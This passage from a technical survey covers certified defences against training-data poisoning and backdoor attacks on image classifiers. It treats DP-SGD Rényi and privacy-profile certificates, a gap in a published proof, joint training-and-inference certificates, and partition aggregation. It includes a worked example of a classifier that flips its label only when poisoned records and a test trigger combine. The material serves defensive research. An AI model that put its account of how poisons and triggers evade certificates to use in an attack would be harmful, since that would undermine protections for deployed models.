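All the Rényi radii depend on a bound for R changed records. Liu and colleagues derived one for DP-SGD because Rényi group-privacy results for arbitrary mechanisms are looser. If two datasets differ in R records, a batch contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^R, where γ is the sampling rate. The theorem treats the group as a single record with this higher sampling rate and leaves the noise multiplier unchanged. On MNIST, γ is 128/60,000, so 100 poisoned records would count as one record that appears in 19% of the batches.

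Saxena and colleagues explain a gap in the proof in an appendix to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. The proof assumes that changing R records moves the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, but clipping ensures this only for one record. Poisoned records in the same batch can each move the sum by C in the same direction, so if all R land in one batch, they can move it by RC.

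The corrected theorem keeps the sampling rate 1 − (1 − γ)^R but divides the noise multiplier σ_train by R. For 100 poisons and σ_train = 3, the effective noise is 0.03. Like the original proof, the corrected one compares a dataset only with a larger one that contains it. Neither proof addresses a poisoner who replaces records, which involves both removing and adding them.

The size of the correction is easiest to see at order 2. For a sampling rate q and noise s, the divergence of one step when the larger dataset comes first is

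ln(1 + q²·(e^(1/s²) − 1)).

With the MNIST settings and five poisons, the original theorem gives a divergence of 0.000013 per step and the corrected one gives 0.0017, about 130 times as much. With 100 poisons, the values are 0.0043 and 1,108. The last value rules out any certificate at this order after a single step, and training takes hundreds of steps.

The corrected theorem is valid, but these figures greatly overstate the effect of 100 poisons because the theorem treats a batch with one poison as if it contained all 100. About 17% of batches would contain exactly one poison, and only 2% would contain two or more. Accounting for the actual number in each batch, as the tight analysis of DP-SGD does, gives 0.0055 per step at order 2. By this measure, the original theorem understates the effect of 100 poisons by about a fifth. For 193 poisons, the largest radius in the table, the original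 theorem gives 0.0133, which is more than a third below the exact value of 0.0209.

The published Rényi radii therefore have no valid proof, though the true radii may not be far smaller. Order 2 is only a rough guide, since a certificate can use any order, and higher orders put more weight on the rare batches with many poisons. The comparison with other defences is also in doubt, because on MNIST a reduction of about 7% would bring the median of 127 down to DPA's 118. Saxena and colleagues did not recompute these radii, but trained new models and plotted the corrected Rényi bound next to their own.

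The March 2024 revision of *Enhancing the Antidote* still contains the faulty assumption. The same group has since applied the approach to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past decisions. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that performance falls by no more than half when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned. They again use the outcomes guarantee and noisy, subsampled training, so this figure too holds only if their bound for R changes allows for several poisoned examples in one batch.

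## DP-SGD alone: the tight certificate from the privacy profile

Even with a correct bound for groups of records, the Rényi certificates would guarantee less robustness than DP-SGD's noise provides, because they use only a summary of the noise. The certificate in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the whole privacy profile, the curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. No stronger certificate is possible for a defender who knows only the class probabilities and treats the model as a black box.

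### What a summary leaves out

The effect of plain Gaussian noise has a simple exact formula, so we can use it to show how much information a summary can lose. The earlier perturbation of norm 0.3 shifts the noise by 1.2 standard deviations and could cut the top class's share from 95% to 67% at worst. Privacy researchers usually fix δ at a value such as 10⁻⁵, which makes the smallest valid ε about 5.4 for this noise. From that pair alone, a defender can conclude only that the top class keeps a share of at least 0.4%. The Rényi bound that Liu and colleagues used guarantees 54% if the defender picks the best order and applies the bound to all other labels together.

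The pair (5.4, 10⁻⁵) is correct, but it mainly describes outputs so rare that they hardly matter here. The most useful pair for this prediction is ε ≈ 1.25 with δ ≈ 0.153. A δ of 15% would be worthless as a privacy guarantee, but in the certificate this pair limits the total probability of the other labels to e^1.25 × 0.05 + 0.153, or about 33%. The top class therefore keeps at least 67%, which is the tight bound.

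A Rényi bound loses less information because it covers many orders, but it still loses some. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) describes the conversion from Rényi privacy to (ε, δ) as lossy. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) makes a related point about zero-concentrated privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence at every order. Any mechanism at least as private as Gaussian noise satisfies such a limit, but a mechanism can satisfy the limit without being that private.

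### Telling two training sets apart

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, keep all the information by treating privacy as a hypothesis test. An observer sees a trained model and guesses whether it came from D, the company's training set, or from D′, a version of D with R changes. A false positive is a guess of D′ when the model came from D, and a false negative is a guess of D when it came from D′. An observer who always guesses D makes no false positives but makes a false negative every time the model came from D′.

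The trade-off function of the two output distributions gives, for each false-positive rate α (no longer the sampling error), the lowest false-negative rate that any guessing rule can achieve. If the changes have no effect on training, the observer can do no better than chance, and the trade-off function is 1 − α. The easier the distributions are to tell apart, the lower the curve. Training is f-differentially private if the trade-off function for every pair of neighbouring datasets is at least f(α) at every α.

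The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best rule, which guesses D′ when the output is sufficiently more likely under D′ than under D. If an attack moves Gaussian noise by μ standard deviations, the resulting trade-off function is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A single pair (ε, δ) guarantees only the cruder curve

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)},

which consists of two sloping lines and a flat stretch at zero. Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025), in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*, explain that a flat stretch leaves room for outputs that reveal with certainty which dataset the mechanism used. Gaussian noise never produces such an output, but a defender who knows only one pair with δ > 0 has to allow for it. Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026), in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, note that a symmetric trade-off function is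 equivalent to a possibly infinite collection of (ε, δ) guarantees. A certificate based on one pair uses one member of that collection.

### A classifier is also a guessing rule

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* to certify smoothed predictions for perturbed pictures, but their argument holds for any randomised mechanism, including training. Suppose models trained on D label a test picture "ship" with probability p1 and "truck", the runner-up, with probability p2.

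An observer could guess D′ whenever a model labels the picture anything other than "ship". The false-positive rate of this rule is 1 − p1. Its false-negative rate is the probability of "ship" after the attack, which therefore cannot fall below f(1 − p1). The observer could also guess D′ whenever the label is "truck". This rule has a false-positive rate of p2, and its false-negative rate is the probability that a model trained on D′ does not answer "truck". That probability is at least f(p2), so the probability of "truck" after the attack is at most 1 − f(p2). The prediction stands if

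f(1 − p1) + f(p2) > 1.

For Gaussian noise, this condition gives exactly the radius that Cohen and colleagues found. PixelDP's radius was smaller because it used only one (ε, δ) pair and a loose formula for the noise, not because of differential privacy itself.

Lyu and colleagues wanted the privacy framework because it handles several noisy steps, where later steps may depend on earlier results. Their classifier uses one noisy copy of an image to decide which regions matter, masks the rest, and then takes a second noisy copy. Two copies with noise σ₁ and σ₂ give the same guarantee as one copy with noise 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), so adapting the second copy to the first does not weaken the guarantee. Against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, the method raised ordinary accuracy by 1 to 15 percentage points on benchmarks built from CIFAR-10 and face photographs, and certified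 accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points.

Gaussian steps are easy to combine because the result is again Gaussian noise. But DP-SGD adds its noise to randomly sampled batches, so the trade-off function of thousands of such steps has no convenient formula. Saxena and colleagues therefore first compute the privacy profile, then convert it into a trade-off function.

### Two descriptions of one region

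For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, the hockey-stick divergence is

H_ε(P‖Q) = ∫ max{p(z) − e^ε·q(z), 0} dz.

The integral includes only outputs where p exceeds e^ε·q, so it equals the largest value of P(S) − e^ε·Q(S) over all sets S of outputs. This is the smallest δ for which the privacy inequality holds for this P and Q. The privacy profile δ(ε) is the largest divergence over all pairs of datasets D and D′ that the attack allows, where P is the output distribution for D and Q is the one for D′. Saxena and colleagues define it for every real ε, including negative values.

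The relation between the profile and the trade-off function can be seen in a square with the false-positive rate α on the horizontal axis and the false-negative rate β on the vertical axis. Each guessing rule is a point in this square. The achievable points form a convex region because an observer can reach any point on the line segment between two rules by choosing between them at random.

The trade-off function is the lower boundary of this region. The profile describes the same boundary by the straight lines that touch it from below. For each ε, one of these lines has slope −e^(−ε) and meets the horizontal axis at 1 − δ(ε). At ε = 0, for example, the line means that the two error rates of any rule add up to at least 1 − δ(0).

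The equation of these lines follows from the privacy inequality. Let S be the set of outputs for which a rule guesses D. The probability of S is 1 − α under P and β under Q, so the inequality reads 1 − α ≤ e^ε·β + δ(ε). Rearranging it gives

β ≥ e^(−ε)·(1 − δ(ε) − α).

This holds for every ε, and the highest of the lines at each α gives the boundary:

f(α) = sup over ε of e^(−ε)·(1 − δ(ε) − α).

Dong and colleagues proved this equivalence for symmetric changes, where swapping D and D′ gives another change of the same kind. In that case, non-negative values of ε are enough. Saxena and colleagues extended the equivalence to asymmetric changes, which they needed because reversing an attack that adds 80 records and removes 20 gives a different attack, one that adds 20 and removes 80.

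### The certificate

Putting α = 1 − p1 and α = p2 into the conversion turns the condition of Lyu and colleagues into the certificate of Saxena and colleagues. The prediction stands if

max over ε of e^(−ε)·(p1 − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)·(1 − p2 − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is a lower bound on the probability of "ship" after the attack, and the second is a lower bound on the probability of any label except "truck". If they add up to more than 1, "ship" is still more probable than "truck". Every other label had probability at most p2 before the attack, so the same bound covers them. The two terms can use different values of ε.

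A defender does not have to find the best ε exactly, because every ε gives a valid bound. Privacy software returns an upper bound on the profile δ(ε), which is also safe to use. Overestimating δ(ε) lowers both terms, so the defender may miss a valid certificate but cannot produce a false one.

The certificate also combines the two earlier conditions from pure ε-privacy, which compare the top class with the runner-up and with all other labels together. For p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 per record, those conditions alone certify 14 and 16 changes, respectively. The trade-off function for pure privacy certifies 18, with no additional assumption about training.

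Gaussian noise provides a check on the formula. If the attack moves the noise by μ standard deviations, the profile is

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε·Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Setting the derivative of e^(−ε)·(p1 − δ(ε)) to zero gives Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) = p1, so the best value is ε = μ²/2 − μ·Φ⁻¹(p1). At this ε, the first two parts of the expression cancel and leave Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − μ), the half-space bound. The second term becomes Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p2) − μ) in the same way. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when

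μ < ½·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)),

and with μ = ρ/σ_test this is the known radius. For the perturbation of norm 0.3, the best ε is −1.25 in both terms, so a defender who tried only positive values in this formula would miss the exact bound.

### One step of DP-SGD under attack

Computing δ(ε) for DP-SGD directly would require finding the worst case over all datasets and over the gradients of a network with millions of weights. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (Zhu, Dong and Wang, 2021) introduced a substitute called a dominating pair, which is a pair of simple distributions P and Q with δ(ε) ≤ H_ε(P‖Q) for every ε. Telling the real outputs apart is never easier than telling P from Q, so a certificate computed from P and Q is valid for the real training run.

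Schuchardt and colleagues derived such a pair for one DP-SGD step when an attacker removes r₋ records and adds r₊ others. With distances measured in units of the clipping length C, the pair is

P = Σᵢ Binom(i; r₋, γ)·N(i, σ_train²), for i from 0 to r₋,

Q = Σⱼ Binom(j; r₊, γ)·N(−j, σ_train²), for j from 0 to r₊.

Here Binom(i; r₋, γ) is the probability that exactly i of the r₋ records enter the batch. P represents a step on D, which still contains the records the attacker will remove, and Q represents a step on D′. Each removed record in the batch shifts the centre of the noise by one unit, and each added record in the batch shifts it by one unit in the opposite direction.

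The proof groups the batches by the number of changed records they contain, then matches batches that have the same unchanged records. A batch with i removed records and a matching batch with j added ones therefore differ in i + j records. Clipping limits the distance between the centres of their noise distributions. The distributions are easiest to tell apart when the centres are evenly spaced along one line, so the proof needs to consider only one dimension.

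If the attacker stamps and relabels 50 of the company's 50,000 pictures, then r₋ = r₊ = 50 and R = 100. At γ = 0.00256, about 88% of batches contain none of the 50 original pictures, 11.3% contain one and 0.7% contain more. The same percentages apply to the stamped versions in D′. P and Q therefore consist mostly of the same Gaussian centred at zero. Unlike the Rényi proofs, the pair (P, Q) covers attackers who replace records.

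The usual alternative is to compute a privacy guarantee for one record and then apply a general rule for groups. That rule does not account for how unlikely it is that many of the group's records share a batch. Schuchardt and colleagues found that, for a single step with strong noise and a low sampling rate, the rule's bound was close to their exact bound, but the small errors accumulated over many steps. With σ_train = 5, γ = 0.001, a group of 16 records and a target of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the general rule allowed fewer than 100 training steps, while the joint analysis allowed more than 1,000.

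### Checking every split of R

An attacker with R changes can divide them between additions and removals in R + 1 ways, and each split has its own dominating pair and profile. Saxena and colleagues require the sum in the certificate to exceed 1 for every split, so R = 100 requires 101 checks. Smaller attacks need no separate checks, because a record with a zero gradient counts as a change but has no effect.

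The defender could save work by taking the largest δ(ε) over all splits at each ε and checking the certificate once. This is valid, but it never certifies more than checking each split separately. The combined profile may take its value from 100 additions at one ε and from 100 removals at another, whereas a real attack has only one split, and a separate check can use the best ε for that split.

The error region shows the same difference. Each split has a convex boundary, but the pointwise minimum of several convex curves can have upward dents. Straight lines drawn below the curve cannot reach into these dents, so a single profile allows the attacker error rates that no split achieves.

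Saxena and colleagues plot this gap for 100 changes at γ = 0.00256, and the separate checks give a higher curve. The plot uses σ_train = 0.05, but their experiments use 3, where the gain is probably much smaller. They observe that when σ_train/γ is large, one step behaves much like Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_train/γ. In this approximation, each addition or removal moves the noise by one unit, so all splits of R have the same trade-off function.

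They also describe the approach of Lyu and colleagues as provably weaker. This applies when a single trade-off function is used for all splits, but checking its condition separately for each split gives the same certificate as the privacy profiles.

The approximation also gives a rough estimate of how much the profile improves on a single (ε, δ) pair. Over T steps, R changes shift the noise by about μ = Rγ√T/σ_train standard deviations. For the earlier run with γ = 0.01, σ_train = 4 and T = 10,000, that is 0.25 per change. If 1,000 trained models all agree, the lower bound on p1 is 0.993 and the certificate holds for shifts of up to 2.46, or nine changes. The pair ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵ certified at most three, though part of the improvement comes from adding up the steps more accurately.

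Nine is an estimate, not a certificate, because the approximation understates the effect of batches with several changed records. For 100 poisons in the MNIST setting described earlier, the approximation gives a Rényi divergence of 0.0051 per step at order 2, while the exact value is 0.0055.

### What "tight" means

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that no smaller bound on the profile is possible without further information about the data or the gradients by constructing a case that reaches the bound. Every record the attacker removes has a gradient of length C in one direction, every added record has a gradient of length C in the opposite direction, and the remaining records contribute nothing. A step on this data produces exactly the mixtures P and Q along that direction.

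The worst-case classifier assigns "ship" to the outputs that the attack makes relatively rarer, until their total probability before the attack is p1. It then assigns "truck" to the outputs that become relatively more common, until their total probability before the attack is p2. These sets have the same role as the half-spaces for Gaussian noise. If the sum in the certificate is below 1 for some split, this classifier has the observed probabilities and the attack changes its label. A certificate that uses only p1 and p2 cannot rule this case out, and Saxena and colleagues call theirs tight in this black-box sense.

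Privacy research also uses "tight" in a weaker sense. An older bound on the effect of sampling batches is tight given only the (ε, δ) parameters of the noisy step, because some mechanism with those parameters attains it, though that mechanism need not be Gaussian noise. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that, for Gaussian noise with Poisson sampling and one changed record, this kind of bound coincides with the kind that uses the Gaussian shape, which had hidden the difference. For two or more changed records, the bound that uses the Gaussian shape is stronger.

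Neither sense of tightness measures how much poisoning a particular network can withstand. The worst case requires every changed record to shift the gradient by the maximum amount along the same line at every step. In a real network, gradients differ between pictures and change during training, so a prediction may survive many more changes than the certificate covers. The certificate a defender computes is also slightly weaker than the tight one, because the software rounds δ(ε) up and the defender has to estimate p1 and p2 from a limited number of trained models.

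## DP-SGD with Gaussian noise at inference: how the joint certificate is built

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test picture. Separate certificates for poisoning and for test-time perturbations each assume that the attacker changes only one of them. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* builds a joint certificate by adding noise during both training and inference and treating the two as one randomised mechanism with one privacy profile. The condition on p1, p2 and δ(ε) from the poisoning certificate then applies unchanged, and most of the work is in computing the profile.

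### A model and a noisy picture in every draw

The mechanism takes a training set D and a test picture x, and returns two random outputs:

M(D, x) = (w, x̃), with w drawn from DP-SGD(D) and x̃ drawn from N(x, σ_test²·I).

Here w is the network's weights after T steps of DP-SGD, and x̃ is the test image with Gaussian noise added to every colour value. w and x̃ are drawn independently. The rule φ runs the network with weights w on x̃, so the smoothed classifier g returns the most probable label over both sources of randomness.

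In the running example, the company trains a model on its 50,000 pictures, adds noise to the test picture and records the predicted label as one vote. It then repeats the whole process many times, each time with new batches, new training noise and new noise on the picture. The share of votes for "ship" estimates p1. Each vote needs its own trained model because the binomial bound on p1 holds only for independent votes. If the company showed 1,000 noisy copies to one model, the votes would all depend on the same training run.

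Adding noise to the training images as well does not affect the certificate, because DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to length at most C whether or not the image is noisy.

Suppose the attacker adds r₊ records, removes r₋ records and moves the test image by at most ρ, where r₊ + r₋ = R. Let δ(ε) be the privacy profile of M for this attack. The label stays the same if the two terms of the poisoning certificate, computed with this profile, add up to more than 1. If this holds for each of the R + 1 ways to split R into r₊ and r₋, then g(D′, x′) = g(D, x) for every D′ within distance R of D and every x′ within ρ of x.

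A test perturbation of size exactly ρ gives the largest divergence at every ε, so its profile also covers smaller perturbations, and they don't need to be split by size. The certificate therefore takes R + 1 checks for any ρ.

When ρ = 0, the attack does not change the distribution of the noisy picture, so the profile is that of DP-SGD alone and the condition becomes the poisoning certificate. When R = 0, the attack does not change the distribution of the trained model, so only the Gaussian noise on the picture contributes to the profile and the condition gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

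In both special cases, p1 and p2 still average over both kinds of noise. At R = 0, the radius applies to the vote of many randomly trained models, whereas Cohen and colleagues certify one fixed network. At ρ = 0, the models still vote on noisy images, which usually lowers p1, so a defender worried only about poisoning would do better to leave out the image noise.

### Why trade-off functions are hard to combine

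A trade-off function describes each noisy step exactly, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives a rule for combining the functions for training and inference. If f is the trade-off function of P and Q, and f′ is that of P′ and Q′, the two steps together have the trade-off function of the product distributions P × P′ and Q × Q′. The rule is also exact, and it holds even when the second step uses the output of the first.

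The rule defines the combined function but does not provide a way to calculate it. An observer who sees both outputs does best by multiplying their likelihood ratios and guessing D′ when the product favours it. To find the error rates of this strategy, one needs the distribution of the product, or equivalently of the sum of the two log-likelihood ratios. For one step of DP-SGD with a single added record, the log-likelihood ratio at output y is

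−ln(1 − γ + γ·exp(−(2y + 1)/(2σ_train²))),

in units where the clipping length C is 1. The joint certificate adds up thousands of such terms and one more with a different distribution. Saxena and colleagues conclude that trade-off functions describe this mixed composition exactly but do not make it tractable.

Their solution is to work with the log-likelihood ratios themselves. For a dominating pair P and Q, the privacy loss is L = ln(p(z)/q(z)) with z drawn from P, and its distribution is the privacy loss distribution. The losses of separate steps add up, so the distribution for the whole procedure is the convolution of the distributions for its steps. The profile follows from

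δ(ε) = Σ over ℓ of Pr[L = ℓ]·max{1 − e^(ε−ℓ), 0}.

Suppose, for example, that one step has a privacy loss of +0.1 with probability 0.525 and −0.1 with probability 0.475. Two such steps have a total loss of 0.2 with probability 0.276, 0 with probability 0.499 and −0.2 with probability 0.226. At ε = 0.1, one step has δ = 0 because its loss never exceeds 0.1. For two steps, δ(0.1) = 0.276 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or about 0.026.

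### The procedure

For one split of R, the calculation has six stages.

1. *The training pair.* The defender takes the pair of Gaussian mixtures that Schuchardt and colleagues derived for one DP-SGD step with r₋ removed and r₊ added records. Later steps start from weights that earlier steps produced, but the same pair is valid at every step because clipping works the same way whatever the current weights are. Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues (2022), in *Connect the Dots*, restate the theorem that makes this sufficient: if each pair is valid for all possible earlier outputs, the product of the pairs dominates the whole sequence.
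2. *The picture pair.* For the noisy picture, the pair is N(0, σ_test²) and N(ρ, σ_test²). One dimension is enough, as it was for the half-space bound.
3. *Discretisation.* The software replaces each continuous loss distribution with one on a finite grid, chosen so that it never underestimates δ.
4. *Convolution.* The software convolves T copies of the training distribution with one copy of the picture distribution.
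5. *The profile.* The formula above turns the result into δ(ε) for positive and negative ε.
6. *The test.* The defender inserts δ(ε), p1 and p2 into the condition and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.

The defender repeats this for every split, so R = 20 takes 21 runs. The first five stages don't depend on the content of the test picture, so the defender can compute each profile once and use it for all test pictures. Only p1 and p2 differ between pictures. The defender can also reuse the convolved training distribution for every value of ρ.

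The convolution is fast because a fast Fourier transform turns it into multiplication. The software can transform the training distribution once, raise each transformed value to the power T, multiply by the transform of the picture distribution and transform back.

### Rounding without losing the guarantee

The grid makes the computation feasible. If each of T steps has two possible losses and all the values differ, the total can take up to 2^T values. On a grid, most of these sums coincide. Doroshenko and colleagues note that exact composition is #P-complete, and so probably infeasible at scale, when each mechanism has its own (ε, δ) pair and nothing else is known about it. Numerical accounting is inexact, but its error is small and in a known direction.

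An older method, Privacy Buckets, rounds every loss up to the next grid point. This is safe because a larger loss can only raise δ, but the errors accumulate. With a grid spacing of 0.0001, rounding up adds an average of 0.00005 to the loss at each step, or about 0.16 over 3,125 steps. The extra 0.16 multiplies the guaranteed share of the top class by e^(−0.16), about 0.855, which would reduce the number of certified changes in the example below from 34 to about 30.

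Doroshenko and colleagues avoid most of this error. They plot the hockey-stick divergence against e^ε, which gives a convex curve, compute its exact value at each grid point and join the points with straight lines. A line segment joining two points on a convex curve never lies below the curve, so the result is an upper bound on δ. They also prove that no other upper bound built on the same grid is lower.

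In the loss distribution, this method splits the probability at each loss between the grid points below and above it, in proportions that keep the total probability under both P and Q equal to 1. The errors largely cancel. For the same spacing and 3,125 steps, they add only about 0.000005 to the variance of the total loss, which is close to 1 in the example. For losses above the largest finite grid point, the method assigns some of the probability to an infinite loss, which counts in full towards δ at every ε.

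Saxena and colleagues use this method as implemented in Google's differential privacy library, so their certificate does not need the Gaussian approximation that follows.

### An example with the Gaussian approximation

An approximation shows how R and ρ trade off against each other, which is hard to see from the numerical procedure. The figures in the rest of the example are illustrative calculations, not results that Saxena and colleagues report.

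With their CIFAR-10 settings, σ_train = 3 and γ = 128/50,000, eight passes through the data take T = 3,125 steps. Under the Gaussian approximation described earlier, each step has an effective noise of σ_train/γ ≈ 1,172, so one record shifts each step by about 1/1,172 of a standard deviation.

Each step gives an observer another noisy look at the same small shift. Averaging T looks reduces the noise by a factor of √T, so the shift for the whole run is √3,125/1,172, or about 1/21 of a standard deviation. As before, R changed records shift the output of training by

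μ_train = Rγ√T/σ_train,

which is 0.0477 × R in this example. The shifts of several poisons add directly because the same noise hides all of them, and in the worst case they all push in the same direction. The corresponding result in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* is that a mechanism with shift μ for one record has shift kμ for a group of k.

Suppose p1 = 0.95 and p2 = 0.05, with σ_test = 0.25. The certificate then holds for a total shift of up to ½·(1.645 + 1.645) = 1.645 standard deviations. If the attacker changes only the training data, it holds up to R = 34. If the attacker changes only the picture, it holds up to ρ = 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41, as before.

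When an attack changes both the training data and the test input, the two privacy losses add. The privacy loss of a Gaussian shift μ is normal with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². With R = 20, training has μ_train = 0.954, so its loss has mean 0.455 and variance 0.910. A test perturbation of ρ = 0.3 gives μ_test = ρ/σ_test = 1.2, so its loss has mean 0.72 and variance 1.44. Convolving the two distributions adds their means and variances, which gives mean 1.175 and variance 2.350. A single Gaussian shift of √2.350, or 1.533, has the same loss distribution.

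The joint certificate holds because 1.533 is below 1.645. Both terms of the condition reach their maximum at ε ≈ −1.35, where δ ≈ 0.81. Each term is then about 0.545, so their sum is 1.09. An attacker who changes 20 records and moves the picture by 0.3 can therefore reduce the share of "ship" from 95% to 54.5% at worst.

### The certified region is part of an ellipse

The same addition works for any R and ρ. The combined shift is √(μ_train² + μ_test²), so the certificate holds if

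(Rγ√T/σ_train)² + (ρ/σ_test)² < ¼·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))².

The boundary is a quarter of an ellipse whose endpoints are the two one-sided certificates. In the example, it runs from R = 34.5 on one axis to ρ = 0.41 on the other. At R = 20, the joint certificate covers perturbations up to about ρ = 0.33.

The formula contains squares because training and inference use separate noise. The poisons shift the trained model w, and the perturbation shifts the noisy image x̃. These shifts are perpendicular in the space of pairs (w, x̃), so the total distance is the hypotenuse of a right triangle. The √T in the training formula arises in the same way, because each step draws fresh noise.

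Allowing a small number of changed training records therefore reduces robustness to perturbations only slightly. With ten changed records, the certified ρ falls from 0.41 to 0.39. Towards the end of the ellipse, ρ falls steeply, from 0.20 at 30 records to 0.07 at 34.

The noise levels affect the ellipse both directly and through the votes. Doubling σ_test to 0.5 would double the ellipse's height if the votes stayed the same, but the models would classify the noisier pictures less accurately. If p1 fell to 0.8 and p2 rose to 0.2, the certificate would cover a total shift of only 0.84. The largest ρ would then be 0.42, hardly more than before, while the largest R would drop from 34 to 17. Noise on the picture can thus reduce protection against poisoning even though it doesn't change the training data. Training for four times as many steps would halve the largest R and leave the largest ρ unchanged,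 unless the extra training improved the votes.

### Two certificates that hold separately and fail together

For R = 30 and ρ = 0.35, the 30 changed records give a shift of 1.43 and the perturbation gives a shift of 1.40. Both are below 1.645, so each certificate holds on its own. Together they give a shift of 2.00, which is above 1.645, so the joint certificate fails.

A tighter proof would not remove this failure. Let u be the trained model's position along the direction in which the poisons push it, and v the noisy picture's position along the direction of the perturbation. Both are in standard deviations and have mean zero before the attack. Suppose a classifier answers "ship" when 1.43u + 1.40v is below 3.29 and "truck" otherwise. Its vote changes as follows.

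| Attack | Share of "ship" | Share of "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| 30 changed records | 73% | 27% |
| Perturbation of 0.35 | 75% | 25% |
| Both | 36% | 64% |

This classifier behaves like one with a backdoor. Neither the poisons nor the trigger alone changes the label, but together they change it from ship to truck. A real network need not behave this way, but p1 and p2 are consistent with one that does. A defender with separate poisoning and perturbation certificates for the same prediction therefore cannot conclude that it withstands both attacks at once.

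### Chaining the two certificates

Two one-sided bounds can still give a valid joint certificate if the defender applies them in sequence. The first bound covers the step from (D, x) to (D′, x), in which only the training data change. With R = 20, it guarantees that "ship" keeps a share of at least Φ(1.645 − 0.954), or 75.5%, and that "truck" gets at most 24.5%. The second bound covers the step from (D′, x) to (D′, x′). Starting from these weaker shares, it certifies a radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.755), or about 0.17.

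Chaining works because the second step takes the worst shares that poisoning could have produced, instead of the shares that the defender measured. But the shifts now add directly, and the condition becomes

Rγ√T/σ_train + ρ/σ_test < ½·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

The boundary is the straight line between the two ends of the ellipse. The table compares the largest certified ρ in the example.

| Changed records R | ρ, joint certificate | ρ, chained certificates |
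|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 34 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Chaining loses robustness because it allows a different worst-case classifier in each step. The classifier that loses the most votes to poisoning has a boundary perpendicular to u, and changes in the picture do not affect it, while the classifier that loses the most votes to the perturbation has a boundary perpendicular to v, and poisoning does not affect it. No single classifier is the worst case for both, and the joint certificate has to account for only one classifier at a time.

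Chaining can be exact within the training set, because the shifts from two records add if the records share the same noise and push in the same direction. Dong and colleagues prove that their chaining rule for groups of records cannot be improved in general. It can be improved in the special case of the training set and the test picture, because each has its own noise.

### How far to trust the approximation

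The ellipse is an estimate. The noise on the picture is exactly Gaussian, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the training part. In *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) explain why the training part is close to Gaussian. By a central limit theorem for trade-off functions, many steps that each reveal very little combine to something near a single Gaussian shift. They found this approximation very accurate in their experiments and note that deep learning typically takes at least tens of thousands of steps. The example takes only 3,125.

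The approximation hides the difference between adding and removing records. Bu and colleagues show that adding a single record and removing one have different trade-off functions, each the inverse of the other. A Gaussian trade-off function is its own inverse, so the approximation gives the same result for every split of R between additions and removals.

The approximation also understates the effect of batches with several poisons. A closer estimate for an attack that only adds records uses the variance of the likelihood ratio in each step:

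μ_train² ≈ T·(E[exp(jk/σ_train²)] − 1),

where j and k are independent counts of how many of the R records enter a batch. For R = 20, this raises the training shift from 0.954 to 0.984 and lowers the certified ρ from 0.335 to 0.329. With no perturbation, it lowers the largest R from 34 to 33. The simple formula is therefore slightly too optimistic in this example, but the shape of the region hardly changes.

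The central limit theorem in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* includes an error bound, which could in principle turn the estimate into a proof. For 3,125 nearly Gaussian steps of equal size, the error term is about 0.016. The defender would have to add this amount to the false-positive rate and subtract it from the resulting false-negative rate, which would reduce the largest R from 34 to roughly 30. The theorem also assumes symmetric trade-off functions, but the trade-off function of a DP-SGD step is only approximately symmetric when the attacker adds records.

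Including the noisy picture as one more step in the same theorem would make the bound useless. The theorem relies on many small shifts, but at R = 20 and ρ = 0.3 the picture adds a single large shift that accounts for most of the total, which raises the error term to about 0.43. The defender could apply the theorem to training alone, but would still have to combine the corrected curve with the noise on the picture. Numerical convolution handles the 3,125 tiny losses and the one large loss together, and it doesn't require the total to be close to normal.

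## Partitioned training with Gaussian noise at inference

A defender can also limit poisoning without noisy gradients by using each record to train only one of many models. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into N disjoint partitions, train one model on each and return the label with the most votes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines DPA with Gaussian noise on the test image. The resulting certificate is a short formula that requires no numerical convolution.

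### One record, one vote

To assign a picture to a partition, Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values, divide the sum by N and take the remainder. Any fixed function of the record would work, but the assignment must not depend on other records. Otherwise an attacker could move many pictures to new partitions by inserting one. Training also has to be deterministic, so they sort the records within each partition and fix the random seed. A partition that the attacker has not touched then yields the same model as it would without the attack.

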